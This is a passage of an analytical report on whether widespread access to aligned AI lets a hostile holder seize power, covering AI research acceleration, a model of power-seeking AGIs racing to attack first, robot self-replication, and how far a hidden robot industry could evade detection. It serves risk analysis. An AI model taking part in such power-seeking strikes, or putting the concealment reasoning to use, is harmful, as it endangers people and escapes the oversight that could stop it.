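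By 2026 AI was clearly making AI research faster, though nearly all the figures came from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

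Each of these figures should be discounted somewhat, because more code does not always mean more progress and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often failed at complex debugging. This is good evidence that AI assists technical workers and that they can delegate some work to it.

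Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop sustains itself by tracing the effects of a one-point gain in capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose that gain raises research productivity by a fraction *x*. They assume that a given percentage rise in research effort eventually produces an equal percentage rise in the efficiency of algorithms, because both have roughly tripled each year. Efficiency therefore also rises by *x*, and they estimate from past models that this adds about 6.5*x* points. The loop sustains itself if it adds more than the original one point, so *x* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

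They then estimate *x* from recent history. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than tenfold rise.

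The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, an estimate from a 2024 study. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled annually, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

But 9% is almost certainly too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is exaggerated, and faster engineers do not speed up research in proportion, because research also needs chips. If productivity merely doubled over the 16 points, the gain was about 4% per point, which is too little to meet either threshold. Given OpenAI's increase in AI coding, research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again.

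AI research was probably not sustaining its own acceleration in 2026, although the feedback was getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough to do so. In August 2025, the median forecast of the chance that the growth rate of effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among people with excellent forecasting records. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. His forecast is compatible with the others because it concerns automation rather than acceleration.

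An acceleration might also be too narrow to help much in an attack. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. An AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms but only slowly at running a laboratory or planning a military campaign. Some gains also run out quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. And if one part of the training process improves without limit while another stays the same, the unimproved part soon accounts for nearly all the cost.

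### How speed widens or narrows a lead

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, *m* months later. If the leader's capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Leader's doubling time | Follower 2 months behind | Follower 6 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times less capable | 1.4 times | 2 times |
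| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A six-month lag, which is within the range AISI measured for open-weight models at hacking, matters little if capability doubles once a year. But if it doubles every two months, the follower has an eighth of the leader's capability. In Forethought's units, the leader could run eight times as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. If the leader also has ten times as many chips, it could run eighty times as many researchers.

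The value of *r* determines whether this advantage grows. Suppose two holders have equal hardware, one starts three months after the other, and each takes a month to complete its first doubling. With *r* = 0.8, the leader is six times ahead when the follower starts, about 3.4 times ahead three months later, and 1.5 times ahead after two years. The follower stays three months behind, but that delay matters less as progress slows. With *r* = 1.25, the leader is about 12 times ahead when the follower starts and about 150 times ahead three months later.

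The speed of self-improvement poses a serious problem for the proliferation argument. If self-improvement is fast, a small head start becomes an enormous lead in capability, and Cunningham and colleagues warn of this imbalance between companies and between states. There would then be many holders, but only one or two would be powerful enough to matter. If self-improvement is slow, many holders can stay close to the leader, but none can use it to overtake the others secretly within a few months.

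### *The Polarity Problem*

A lead in capability does not automatically produce a single winner, because the leader also has to attack before the others are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model this contest in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two AGIs that each want power. The first to emerge prepares an attack, and the second prepares a defence. Any attack that comes before the defence is ready succeeds permanently, and any later attack fails. The leader therefore wins if

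attack time < lag + defence time.

If attacks and defences take equally long to prepare, even a tiny lag is fatal to the follower. The follower survives only when attacks take considerably longer to prepare than defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through examples in which the lag and both preparation times are uncertain. With an average lag of 60, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3, in any unit of time, the leader almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15, attack time of 30 and defence time of 3, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

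Takeoff time, the time each AGI needs before it can plan an attack or a defence, doesn't affect which side is ready first, because both sides spend equally long on it. The speed of self-improvement still matters, because faster AI helps the leader unless it also shortens the follower's lag. If an attack takes twelve months to prepare, a defence takes four, and the follower starts six months behind, the follower is ready after ten months and survives. If better AI makes both kinds of work four times faster, the attack takes three months and the defence one. The follower still starts six months late, so its defence isn't ready until month seven, and it loses.

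The paper partly accounts for this. It notes that limiting every AGI's resources would help the follower, because preparation would take longer while the lag stayed the same. It also concedes that takeoff would matter in a more realistic model, where greater capability raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

The same model can be turned round to describe Herd's malcontent, who is probably one of the followers. A follower who attacks wins only if

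lag + attack time < defence time.

With a lag of six months and an attack that takes three months to prepare, the malcontent succeeds only if the leader needs more than nine months to prepare a defence. That would require either a very large advantage for attackers or a leader that has not started to prepare. In the model, a leader that chooses to defend starts at once. A government or company that has not recognised the danger might start later, which could allow the malcontent to succeed.

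In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, attacking becomes less attractive when there are more AGIs and each is unsure whether it is ahead. An attacker has to defeat every rival to rule alone, and an unseen rival may strike first. Having more projects also shortens the lags between them. They tentatively conclude that humanity is safer with many AGIs than with one. If a tenth of AGIs have good values, a single winner has a 10% chance of being good, whereas a large population will almost certainly include some that protect people.

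Herd uses the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion, because a large population will almost certainly contain some malcontents too. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a few hostile holders can do more damage than a larger number of friendly ones can prevent. The attackers in the paper's model are also AGIs that calculate their own advantage, and the fear of failure restrains them. If an attacker loses nothing by failing, it attacks whenever it sees any chance of success. A malcontent who does not care about surviving is close to that case.

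### The version of self-improvement the argument needs

A malcontent who starts behind can overtake the leaders only if self-improvement is fast enough to transform a small holder's position before anyone notices, and if something stops the leaders from using the same speed to stay ahead. Herd does not state the second condition explicitly, but it could be met in a few ways.

Leaders might hold back because they feared losing control of their own AI, or because a government ordered them to stop at a certain level. If they stopped, a follower six months behind, with equal hardware and a doubling time of two months, would catch up in six months and be eight times ahead after a year. The restraint of responsible holders would then let the malcontent win, much as Herd fears that decent people will hesitate to strike first. But equal hardware is a demanding assumption. If the follower had a tenth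 of the chips and doubled every twenty months, it would take five years to catch up, and the leaders could resume work long before that if they noticed.

Software might also approach a limit. The leaders would reach it first and stop improving, and the followers would catch up later. The gap could be enormous for a year and then almost vanish. Many holders would then have equally good software, and their power would depend on how many chips each could run. This fits Herd's scenario better than a race that never ends, but an early leader would still be far superior for a time and could carry out a pivotal act, so Premise 2 has to hold throughout that period.

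Stealing the leader's model could eliminate a follower's lag. But a thief with fewer chips than the leader would improve the model more slowly and immediately start to fall behind again, unless the leader had stopped improving its own model or software was near its limit.

A malcontent who needs only a fixed capability, as in Choussat's version of the argument, does not have to win any of these races. Self-improvement by the leaders then mainly affects how soon the malcontent gets that capability.

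The software half of premise 4, as Herd states it, is therefore doubtful for small holders. It requires that AI research be fully automated, which nobody had achieved by 2026, that progress not depend heavily on large experiments, and that the leaders stop or stall. It is much more plausible for a large company or a government, which already has the chips and the staff. A hostile small holder who wanted to overtake them would need far more hardware, and would have to buy it without attracting attention or build it with robots.

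## Robots and production without human labour

A holder that wants more chips, machines or weapons than it can buy has to make them, which currently takes human workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the example of Agility's RoboFab factory, where the company plans to employ 500 people and aims to build 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Any of those 500 people could refuse to work or go to the police. A supplier could stop delivering, and a government could block shipments at the border.

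Robots that could do all of this work would remove these checks. They could also build more robots, so production could grow without waiting for new workers. The physical half of premise 4 is that a small holder can go from a few machines to a large industry without anyone else cooperating or noticing.

### Robots at work in 2026

Most industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in use in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, September 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year. China installed 354,000, or 59%, compared with about 38,500 in the United States and 36,000 in Japan. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth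 of about 7% a year from 2026.

Production of other kinds of robot is growing faster. Denain and Rivière estimate the following output for 2025, with doubling times based on the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
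| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is weak evidence about the future. It starts from a few hundred machines, and Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, so people mainly buy them for research or marketing. RoboFab was making only 150 to 500 a year at the time of their report. Quadrupeds, by contrast, have customers who use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the world market, have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest quadrupeds cost about $1,600.

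A video of a humanoid folding laundry shows that it can do the task at least once. To do sustained paid work, it must also repeat the task thousands of times at a competitive cost, without someone nearby to step in when it fails. Robotic arms have met that standard for decades in car and electronics factories, but they do narrow tasks and need people to set them up and repair them, so they can't run a factory alone. More general robots, such as humanoids, have almost no record of sustained paid work so far.

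AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that this will change once AGI exists, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. This is plausible for jobs that people can already do by controlling a robot remotely, since the robot then lacks only an AI controller. But if a skilled operator can't use the robot to thread a cable or replace a worn bearing, a more intelligent controller may not be able to either. Good software can make up for some crude hardware. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla is relying on better hardware, with roughly 50 actuators (the motors that move joints) in each hand of its Optimus robot.

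During the war in Ukraine, small workshops with no traditional factories increased production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, to over 2 million a year. Armed groups as well as states can acquire machines that a workshop can assemble, and defenders have to pay to stop them. But drones don't make anything, so owning thousands of them doesn't remove a holder's need for workers and suppliers.

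### How fast a robot workforce could double

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens in three stages when AI can direct physical work. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can collectively make more robots. In the third, very small machines build things at close to physical limits.

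A malcontent in the first stage would still need many people, so premise 4 requires at least the second stage. Forethought expects that stage to come after AI has begun to transform software, and to start more slowly than the software transformation, because producing millions of copies of a new robot takes years.

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long the robot population would initially take to double, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to control it. The first starts from American manufacturing in 2022, which produced value equal to about 48% of its physical capital. If all of that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in roughly two years. This ignores human labour, which makes up about half the costs, but automated factories could run day and night. They think better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor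 of two to four, to a year or less.

Their second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a production cost of about $100,000 (their range for 2025 is $30,000 to $150,000), it would pay for itself in five months. They then lengthen this to one or two years, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, and doubling the robot population in five months would require building new factories in weeks. If robot production no longer included the cost of human thinking, the estimate would fall back to about a year.

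The note's main text therefore gives a doubling time of around a year, although its appendix concludes with "a few years". Either would be much shorter than the roughly seven years the stock of industrial robots last took to double.

Both methods use prices from an economy full of specialised suppliers. A robot costs $100,000 partly because other companies make motors, bearings and chips in enormous numbers. A holder who had to make each part in small batches would pay far more and double more slowly. So the estimates suit a large country or the whole world much better than a secret project.

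Better technology would shorten the time the robot population takes to double. Based on how costs fell in other industries as they grew, Forethought expects the population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three population doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth would take about six and a half weeks, and all ten would take 5.4 years instead of ten.

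A hidden holder would get little of this benefit from its own factories. Costs fall as the total number of robots built by the whole industry grows. If open manufacturers have already built a million, a holder that goes from 100 robots to 100,000 adds only about a tenth to that total. It would have to copy improvements from the open industry or invent its own.

How quickly robots could eventually double their numbers is very uncertain. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* uses animals as a guide, since they also build copies of themselves. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions and fruit flies in days, so the paper takes days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots. A reader on LessWrong objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design, so engineers might do better. But a rat eats food that other organisms have already made,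 and a robot factory has no equivalent unless somebody supplies it with finished materials.

Nobody could double an industry every few weeks with current construction methods. Tesla's Shanghai plant, a fast example, took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West. Assuming a huge surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, they conclude that the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures are for factories run by people and exclude the effect of robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to speed up production after the first few waves.

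### Closure

Whether a robot population can grow without outside help depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can supply for itself. A 1980 NASA summer study examined the idea in the most detail, designing a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A system that could make every part would still lack closure if it needed outside power, or people on Earth to direct it. It must also make enough of each part, quickly enough.

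*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the team's report, shows how little "replication" can mean. In its example, each robot in a row is complete except for one fuse. The first robot picks up a fuse and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work and does the same for the next. Each robot has, in a sense, made another working robot, but whoever built the row did nearly all the work. Robotic arms already help to make other robots, which is a real step towards self-expanding production, but this shows little about closure if the arms are assembling motors and circuit boards from other factories.

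A factory that makes all its own parts must also make the tools for them, and those tools have parts of their own. Suppose the factory starts with *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *k* further kinds. If *k* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If *k* is less than 1, the list ends at *N* / (1 − *k*) kinds, which is ten times the starting number when *k* = 0.9 and a hundred times when *k* = 0.99. A small factory can therefore become very large as its designers try to eliminate the last purchases.

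Raw materials have a similar problem. The NASA team defined an extraction ratio for each element *n*:

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

Here *O*ₙ is the element's share of the finished product, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction of it that the factory extracts. The ratio gives the kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of product. Moon soil is 6.8% aluminium, so at the team's assumed efficiency of 93%, a machine that is 10% aluminium needs 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms.

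If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much soil it must dig. The team found that processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product was enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory built from 18 elements, and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the system's mass on the Moon and send the rest from Earth as "vitamins", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

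The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle but that partial closure was more practical in the near term. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro from the same year as the summer study, presented a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate the technology. By 2026 nobody had built a factory that could copy itself from raw materials.

The world economy makes all its own machines, using human workers, but the NASA team wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Premise 4 depends on that minimum size. A small holder could in theory own such an economy if it fits on a single large site, but if it needs something closer to the industry of a medium-sized country, the holder would have to grow large before it could do without suppliers.

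### A hundred robots

Suppose a malcontent starts with 100 robots and enough equipment for them to make more. Each robot costs $100,000, and the malcontent has to buy parts worth 5% of that from outside.

| Doublings | Robots | Time if doubling yearly | Time if doubling every three months | Total bought-in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 5 years | 15 months | 155 robots' worth ($16 million) |
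| 8 | 25,600 | 8 years | 2 years | 1,275 robots' worth ($128 million) |
| 10 | 102,400 | 10 years | 2.5 years | 5,115 robots' worth ($512 million) |

At a closure of 95%, the malcontent would still have to buy parts. Its spending on them would double as often as the number of robots, so about half of the total would fall within the last doubling. In the faster case, it would have to spend about $256 million in the final three months. To keep its total purchases to roughly the value of the original 100 robots, it would need a closure of 99.9%.

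The bought-in parts are also the hardest for the hostile holder to replace. If suppliers stop selling them, growth stops when the stock runs out, however much steel and aluminium the robots can produce. Buying in 5% of the value can therefore leave a holder almost as dependent on others as buying in 50%.

The table covers only the robots. The malcontent would also need new machine tools, furnaces and power supplies, and these would have to double each time the robots did. If the slowest of them took a year to build, the robots might double every three months for a while, but there would then be too little equipment for them to use.

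### Whether such production could be hidden

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd suggests that a malcontent could hide self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, or as far from Earth as needed if that failed. He is less sure in a reply to a reader, where he writes that the open question is whether such a team could conceal its exponential growth.

The malcontent's assembly plants would be large but not extraordinary, so their floor space alone would not expose the malcontent. If RoboFab reaches 60% of its target, as Denain and Rivière assume, it will make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot. At that rate, building the 51,200 robots needed in the final year of yearly doubling would take about 53,000 square metres. Building them all in the final three months would take about 210,000 square metres, three-quarters of the size of Ford's plant in Louisville. These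 plants would only assemble the robots, and the malcontent would also need facilities to produce parts, metals and electricity.

Purchases of parts would be easier to notice. A humanoid's joints contain reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière think reducers are the tightest limit on humanoid production. The world makes about 3 million a year of one type, the planetary reducer, and their typical humanoid needs six. The malcontent's last 51,200 robots would take about 10% of a year's world supply, or 41% of a quarter's supply if it built them in three months. Suppliers would probably notice a new customer of that size.

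Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. That would lower these shares to about 3% and 10%. A growing robot industry would also make an unusual buyer harder to spot. The malcontent might instead make its own reducers, which need precision machining but no clean rooms.

Chips are much harder to make. A reducer has tolerances of micrometres, while an advanced chip has features measured in nanometres and requires very clean factories and specialised equipment. Robots need some chips for control, and self-improving AI needs far more. A hidden holder that could build everything else would still have to buy chips, the product it needed most.

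Energy is the hardest physical requirement to avoid. If robots ran on 100 watts each, like a human body, 100,000 of them would use 10 megawatts. Mining and refining would use much more. The NASA team's factory did both. After growing a thousandfold from a 100-ton seed, the same growth as in the table, it would have 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, about as much as two large nuclear reactors. A factory on Earth would have to draw that power from the grid, burn fuel for it or cover a large area with solar panels. Nearly all of the power would end up as heat, which would still have to come out somewhere if the factory were underground.

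A project that didn't buy its materials would have to mine them. If each robot weighs 60 kilograms, 100,000 weigh 6,000 tonnes. At the NASA team's ratios, building them would take 270,000 tonnes of Moon soil for a design with 18 elements, and 18 million tonnes for one with 84. Ores on Earth are much richer, so a malcontent there would need to dig less. But the ores lie in different places, so the malcontent would have to run several mines or buy from them.

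Moving the factories into space would take them away from neighbours who might notice them, but it would slow the malcontent down. The initial equipment would have to be launched, and launches are highly visible. The NASA team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, so ten yearly doublings on the Moon would take 20 years. The factory would also depend on deliveries until it could make all of its own parts.

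No one has established how large a hidden industry could get before someone discovered it. That depends on who is looking and whether they connect clues, such as a purchase or a warm patch of ground, that are not useful evidence on their own. The early stages seem fairly easy to miss, because a few thousand robots in one building, with $16 million of purchases over several years, would look like many other businesses.

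Herd's malcontent has to go much further than that to overtake the leaders, and it never catches up if both sides' robots double at the same rate. Suppose the rest of the world has a million capable robots that double yearly, and the malcontent has 100 that double every three months. The malcontent's robots double three more times a year, and it needs about 13.3 extra doublings to close the gap, so it catches up after nearly four and a half years. By then, each side has more than 20 million robots. At 100 watts each, the malcontent's robots use about 2 gigawatts, not counting the energy needed to smelt metal.

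Someone could therefore quite plausibly hide a workshop in which robots make weapons, but very probably not an industry comparable to the rest of the world's. Premise 4 might still hold for an attack that takes only a few thousand robots. The malcontent would be at an enormous disadvantage in production, so the success of such an attack would depend almost entirely on the offence-defence balance.

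### Whether superhuman engineers could raise closure

All of these figures come from machines that human engineers designed. A defender of Herd's argument can reply that an AI far better at engineering would redesign the whole system. Human factories use thousands of kinds of parts and dozens of elements because suppliers sell them cheaply. An engineer who had to make everything on one site would use fewer of both.

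The NASA study gives this reply some support. Without superhuman help, its team cut the number of elements from 84 to 18, which on paper reduced the soil needed for full closure by a factor of about 66. An AI might find robot designs with fewer kinds of part, simpler motors, or electronics that are slow but easy to make. Very small machines would change the calculation even more. They might not need reducers, and bacteria, which double in hours, show that tiny systems can copy themselves from simple materials.

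Simpler designs could help a holder achieve closure but slow production, because a robot with slower electronics and weaker motors may take longer to build the next one. The malcontent in the calculation above needed both closure and speed.

New designs also need testing. Forethought notes that some technologies may not advance faster until an industrial explosion has begun, because progress in them depends on physical facilities for experiments. A malcontent who needs better technology to build a hidden industry may first need the industry in order to develop the technology. An AI could reduce the number of experiments by simulating them, but nobody knows how many it could replace for something like a self-copying microscopic machine. Large holders would have more laboratories and would presumably develop the technology first. They could also use AI as good as the malcontent's to look for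 hidden factories.

An audit of a real automated factory would be the best evidence on closure. The auditor would record what share of the factory's own equipment it could make, by value as well as by weight, and how many hours of human work it still needed. A rise from 50% to 95% over a few years would show that the problem was easier than it looks. If closure stuck at 80% despite much better AI, the last parts would probably be a lasting barrier. Three other things would be informative:

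- the smallest site that has made a complete set of its own machine tools
- the number of physical prototypes that an AI-designed machine needs before it works
- any chip factory that is much smaller and simpler than today's but makes chips good enough for advanced AI.

The last of these would help the proliferation argument most, since chips limit both halves of premise 4.

### Holders that don't need to hide

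A government can build its factories openly, for cars, housing or defence, and keep only its intentions secret. It can supply them from its own mines and power stations and guard them with its own police. A large company could do some of this, but would need its government's permission.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in doing so. They consider whether such a state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. China already installs more industrial robots than all other countries combined, and IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the country's plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system. That doesn't make China or any other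 state a malcontent. But the holders most able to produce without outside help are a few governments, and their rivals can't tell from the number of factories how those governments intend to use them.

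## Who might attack, and what AI would add

A government with enough automated factories to overwhelm its neighbours may not want to. The proliferation argument requires at least one holder who does (premise 5). How likely that is depends on how many holders there are, what they want, and what has stopped people like them in the past.

### What attackers want

Some malcontents want destruction for its own sake. They may expect to die in the attack, so the threat of retaliation does not deter them. Others want to rule, which requires them to survive and win, so they will usually wait until the odds look good. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives an example of each, warning that a fully obedient superintelligence could do great damage in the service of Vladimir Putin or of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released poison gas on the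 Tokyo subway in 1995.

A frightened holder is in the position of a player in a stag hunt, and attacks only for fear of being attacked. Suppose it values lasting peace at 1, being struck first at 0, and striking first at *S*, which is less than 1 because it prefers peace to victory. If it thinks a rival will strike with probability *q*, holding back is worth 1 − *q* on average. Striking looks better whenever

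*q* > 1 − *S*.

If a first strike would leave the holder with 90% of what it values in peace, it has reason to strike once it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is just over 10%. If a strike would leave it with only 30%, that chance must be above 70%. The rival can make the same calculation, and once it knows that the holder would strike at just over 10%, it has more to fear, even if neither side is unusually malicious.

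Each holder has more to fear when there are more holders. If each of ten rivals has a 2% chance of striking, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. But, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, extra rivals also make attacking less attractive, which here means a lower *S*.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) calls the general case a "safe first strike". Bostrom, a philosopher, notes that American war plans leaned much more towards pre-emption in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired reasonably secure means of retaliating, and that the danger would be far smaller if the rivals felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do. For frightened holders, premise 5 therefore depends on how a few governments regard one another and on what a first strike would achieve, and hardly at all on how many wicked people there are.

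Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, similarly sorts catastrophes into war, totalitarian rule, and what he calls decay, which includes the spread of cheap weapons to rogue groups. He ranks war as the biggest threat because it has many precedents and clear routes to enormous damage. His scores are first impressions, and in the 2019 survey he builds on, researchers' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. Still, if he is right, the most dangerous malcontents may be people who don't see themselves as malcontents.

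### The apocalyptic residual

Herd's phrase "any malcontent" suggests a different kind of attacker, one who appears only because so many people have the means to attack. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual", actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or a wish to see what would happen. Bostrom argues that in any large population a small fraction will choose almost any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. The danger comes from members of the apocalyptic residual who also have the means to act.

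If a fraction *p* of *N* holders would attack, the expected number of attackers is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose *p* is one in ten million.

| Holders | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

Nobody has measured *p*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would multiply the expected numbers by at least ten. As a very rough check, about a dozen members of Aum's inner circle personally carried out its crimes, in a country of roughly 125 million people, or about one in ten million. That rate may be too high for a typical country, since Japan is in the calculation only because Aum arose there. It may also be too low, because no record includes people who would have joined in a massacre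 but never had the chance.

The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or world output halves for more than a decade. He considers what a team of five semi-skilled people might make in a year. If each team could make only one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction even if several teams succeeded. But a single team would be enough if it could make something that kills billions, and he thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

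Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. Bostrom expects little from this. If devastation might take anywhere from one attacker to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, the uncertainty spans six tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers is a change of 0.3 of a step, so it lowers the risk by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points. If the uncertainty spans only three steps, the risk falls by 10 points. Bostrom gives the same range, 5% to 10%.

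The table supports Ćirković more in the middle than at the bottom. If there are ten million holders and one attacker is enough for a catastrophe, halving *p* cuts the chance of having an attacker from 63% to 39%, which would be a great achievement. With a billion holders, halving *p* still leaves 50 attackers, down from 100.

### Access does not fall at random

The calculation assumes that holders are as likely as anyone else to be willing to attack. If a willing person is *k* times as likely as the average person to become a holder, the expected number of attackers is *Npk*. The table sets *k* to 1, which is certain to be right only if everyone is a holder.

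While few people have access, *k* could be well below 1. Bostrom points out that a dangerous technology may at first need special equipment, so that only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Employers could then screen the people they hire. People with money and training also tend to have a lot to lose.

On the other hand, malcontents are more likely than most people to look for weapons, and Aum tried hard to get them. If this made willing people a thousand times as likely to become holders, a hundred holders would include 0.01 attackers on average. That is still a small number, so the apocalyptic residual is not the main reason to worry about a world with few holders.

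But one in ten million is plainly too low a figure for would-be rulers when the holders are governments and large companies. People reach the top of such organisations partly because they want power, and far more than one in ten million of the last century's heads of government started a war of conquest. A hundred such holders could quite easily include a malcontent. When there are few holders, premise 5 depends on would-be rulers and frightened governments, and it comes to depend mainly on the apocalyptic residual only when access becomes very wide.

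People can also become more willing to attack once the means exist. Some would never plan a massacre that took years of work but might commit one that took an afternoon. Bostrom adds that after the first such attack, everybody would know it could be done, and others might copy it. Attacks would then come in clusters, so a long period without one would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What held back Aum Shinrikyo

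People willing to kill on a huge scale have mostly lacked the expertise, the money or the materials, or have needed accomplices who might refuse or inform on them. Aum is the best-documented case of a group that had the money and still failed at most of what it tried.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, retells the story and draws lessons from it. Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to bring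 it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

Aum was also willing to spend millions on weapons, but its biological programme appears to have harmed no one. Its chemical attacks of 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The harm was terrible but fell far short of ending the world.

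Aum could buy equipment and buildings but not skill. The man in charge of the biological work had studied for a doctorate in a related field, but he lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice rather than reading. The cult's structure made matters worse because Asahara's lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him. He therefore cannot have had a clear idea of what was failing.

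The cult was brutal in keeping accomplices from leaving or informing on it. Ordinary members staffed its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. When one member became disillusioned and tried to leave, the cult killed him. Members of the inner circle had taken part in earlier crimes, so they could hardly go to the police without incriminating themselves.

The police pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax", according to the CNAS study, but it accidentally delayed the cult's weapons work. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a weapons facility on the land. The cult took this as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its facilities, and it did not resume the biological work in earnest until 1992. Later, neighbours complained about one of its buildings and officers took samples, but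 nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A more alert police force might have stopped the cult years earlier.

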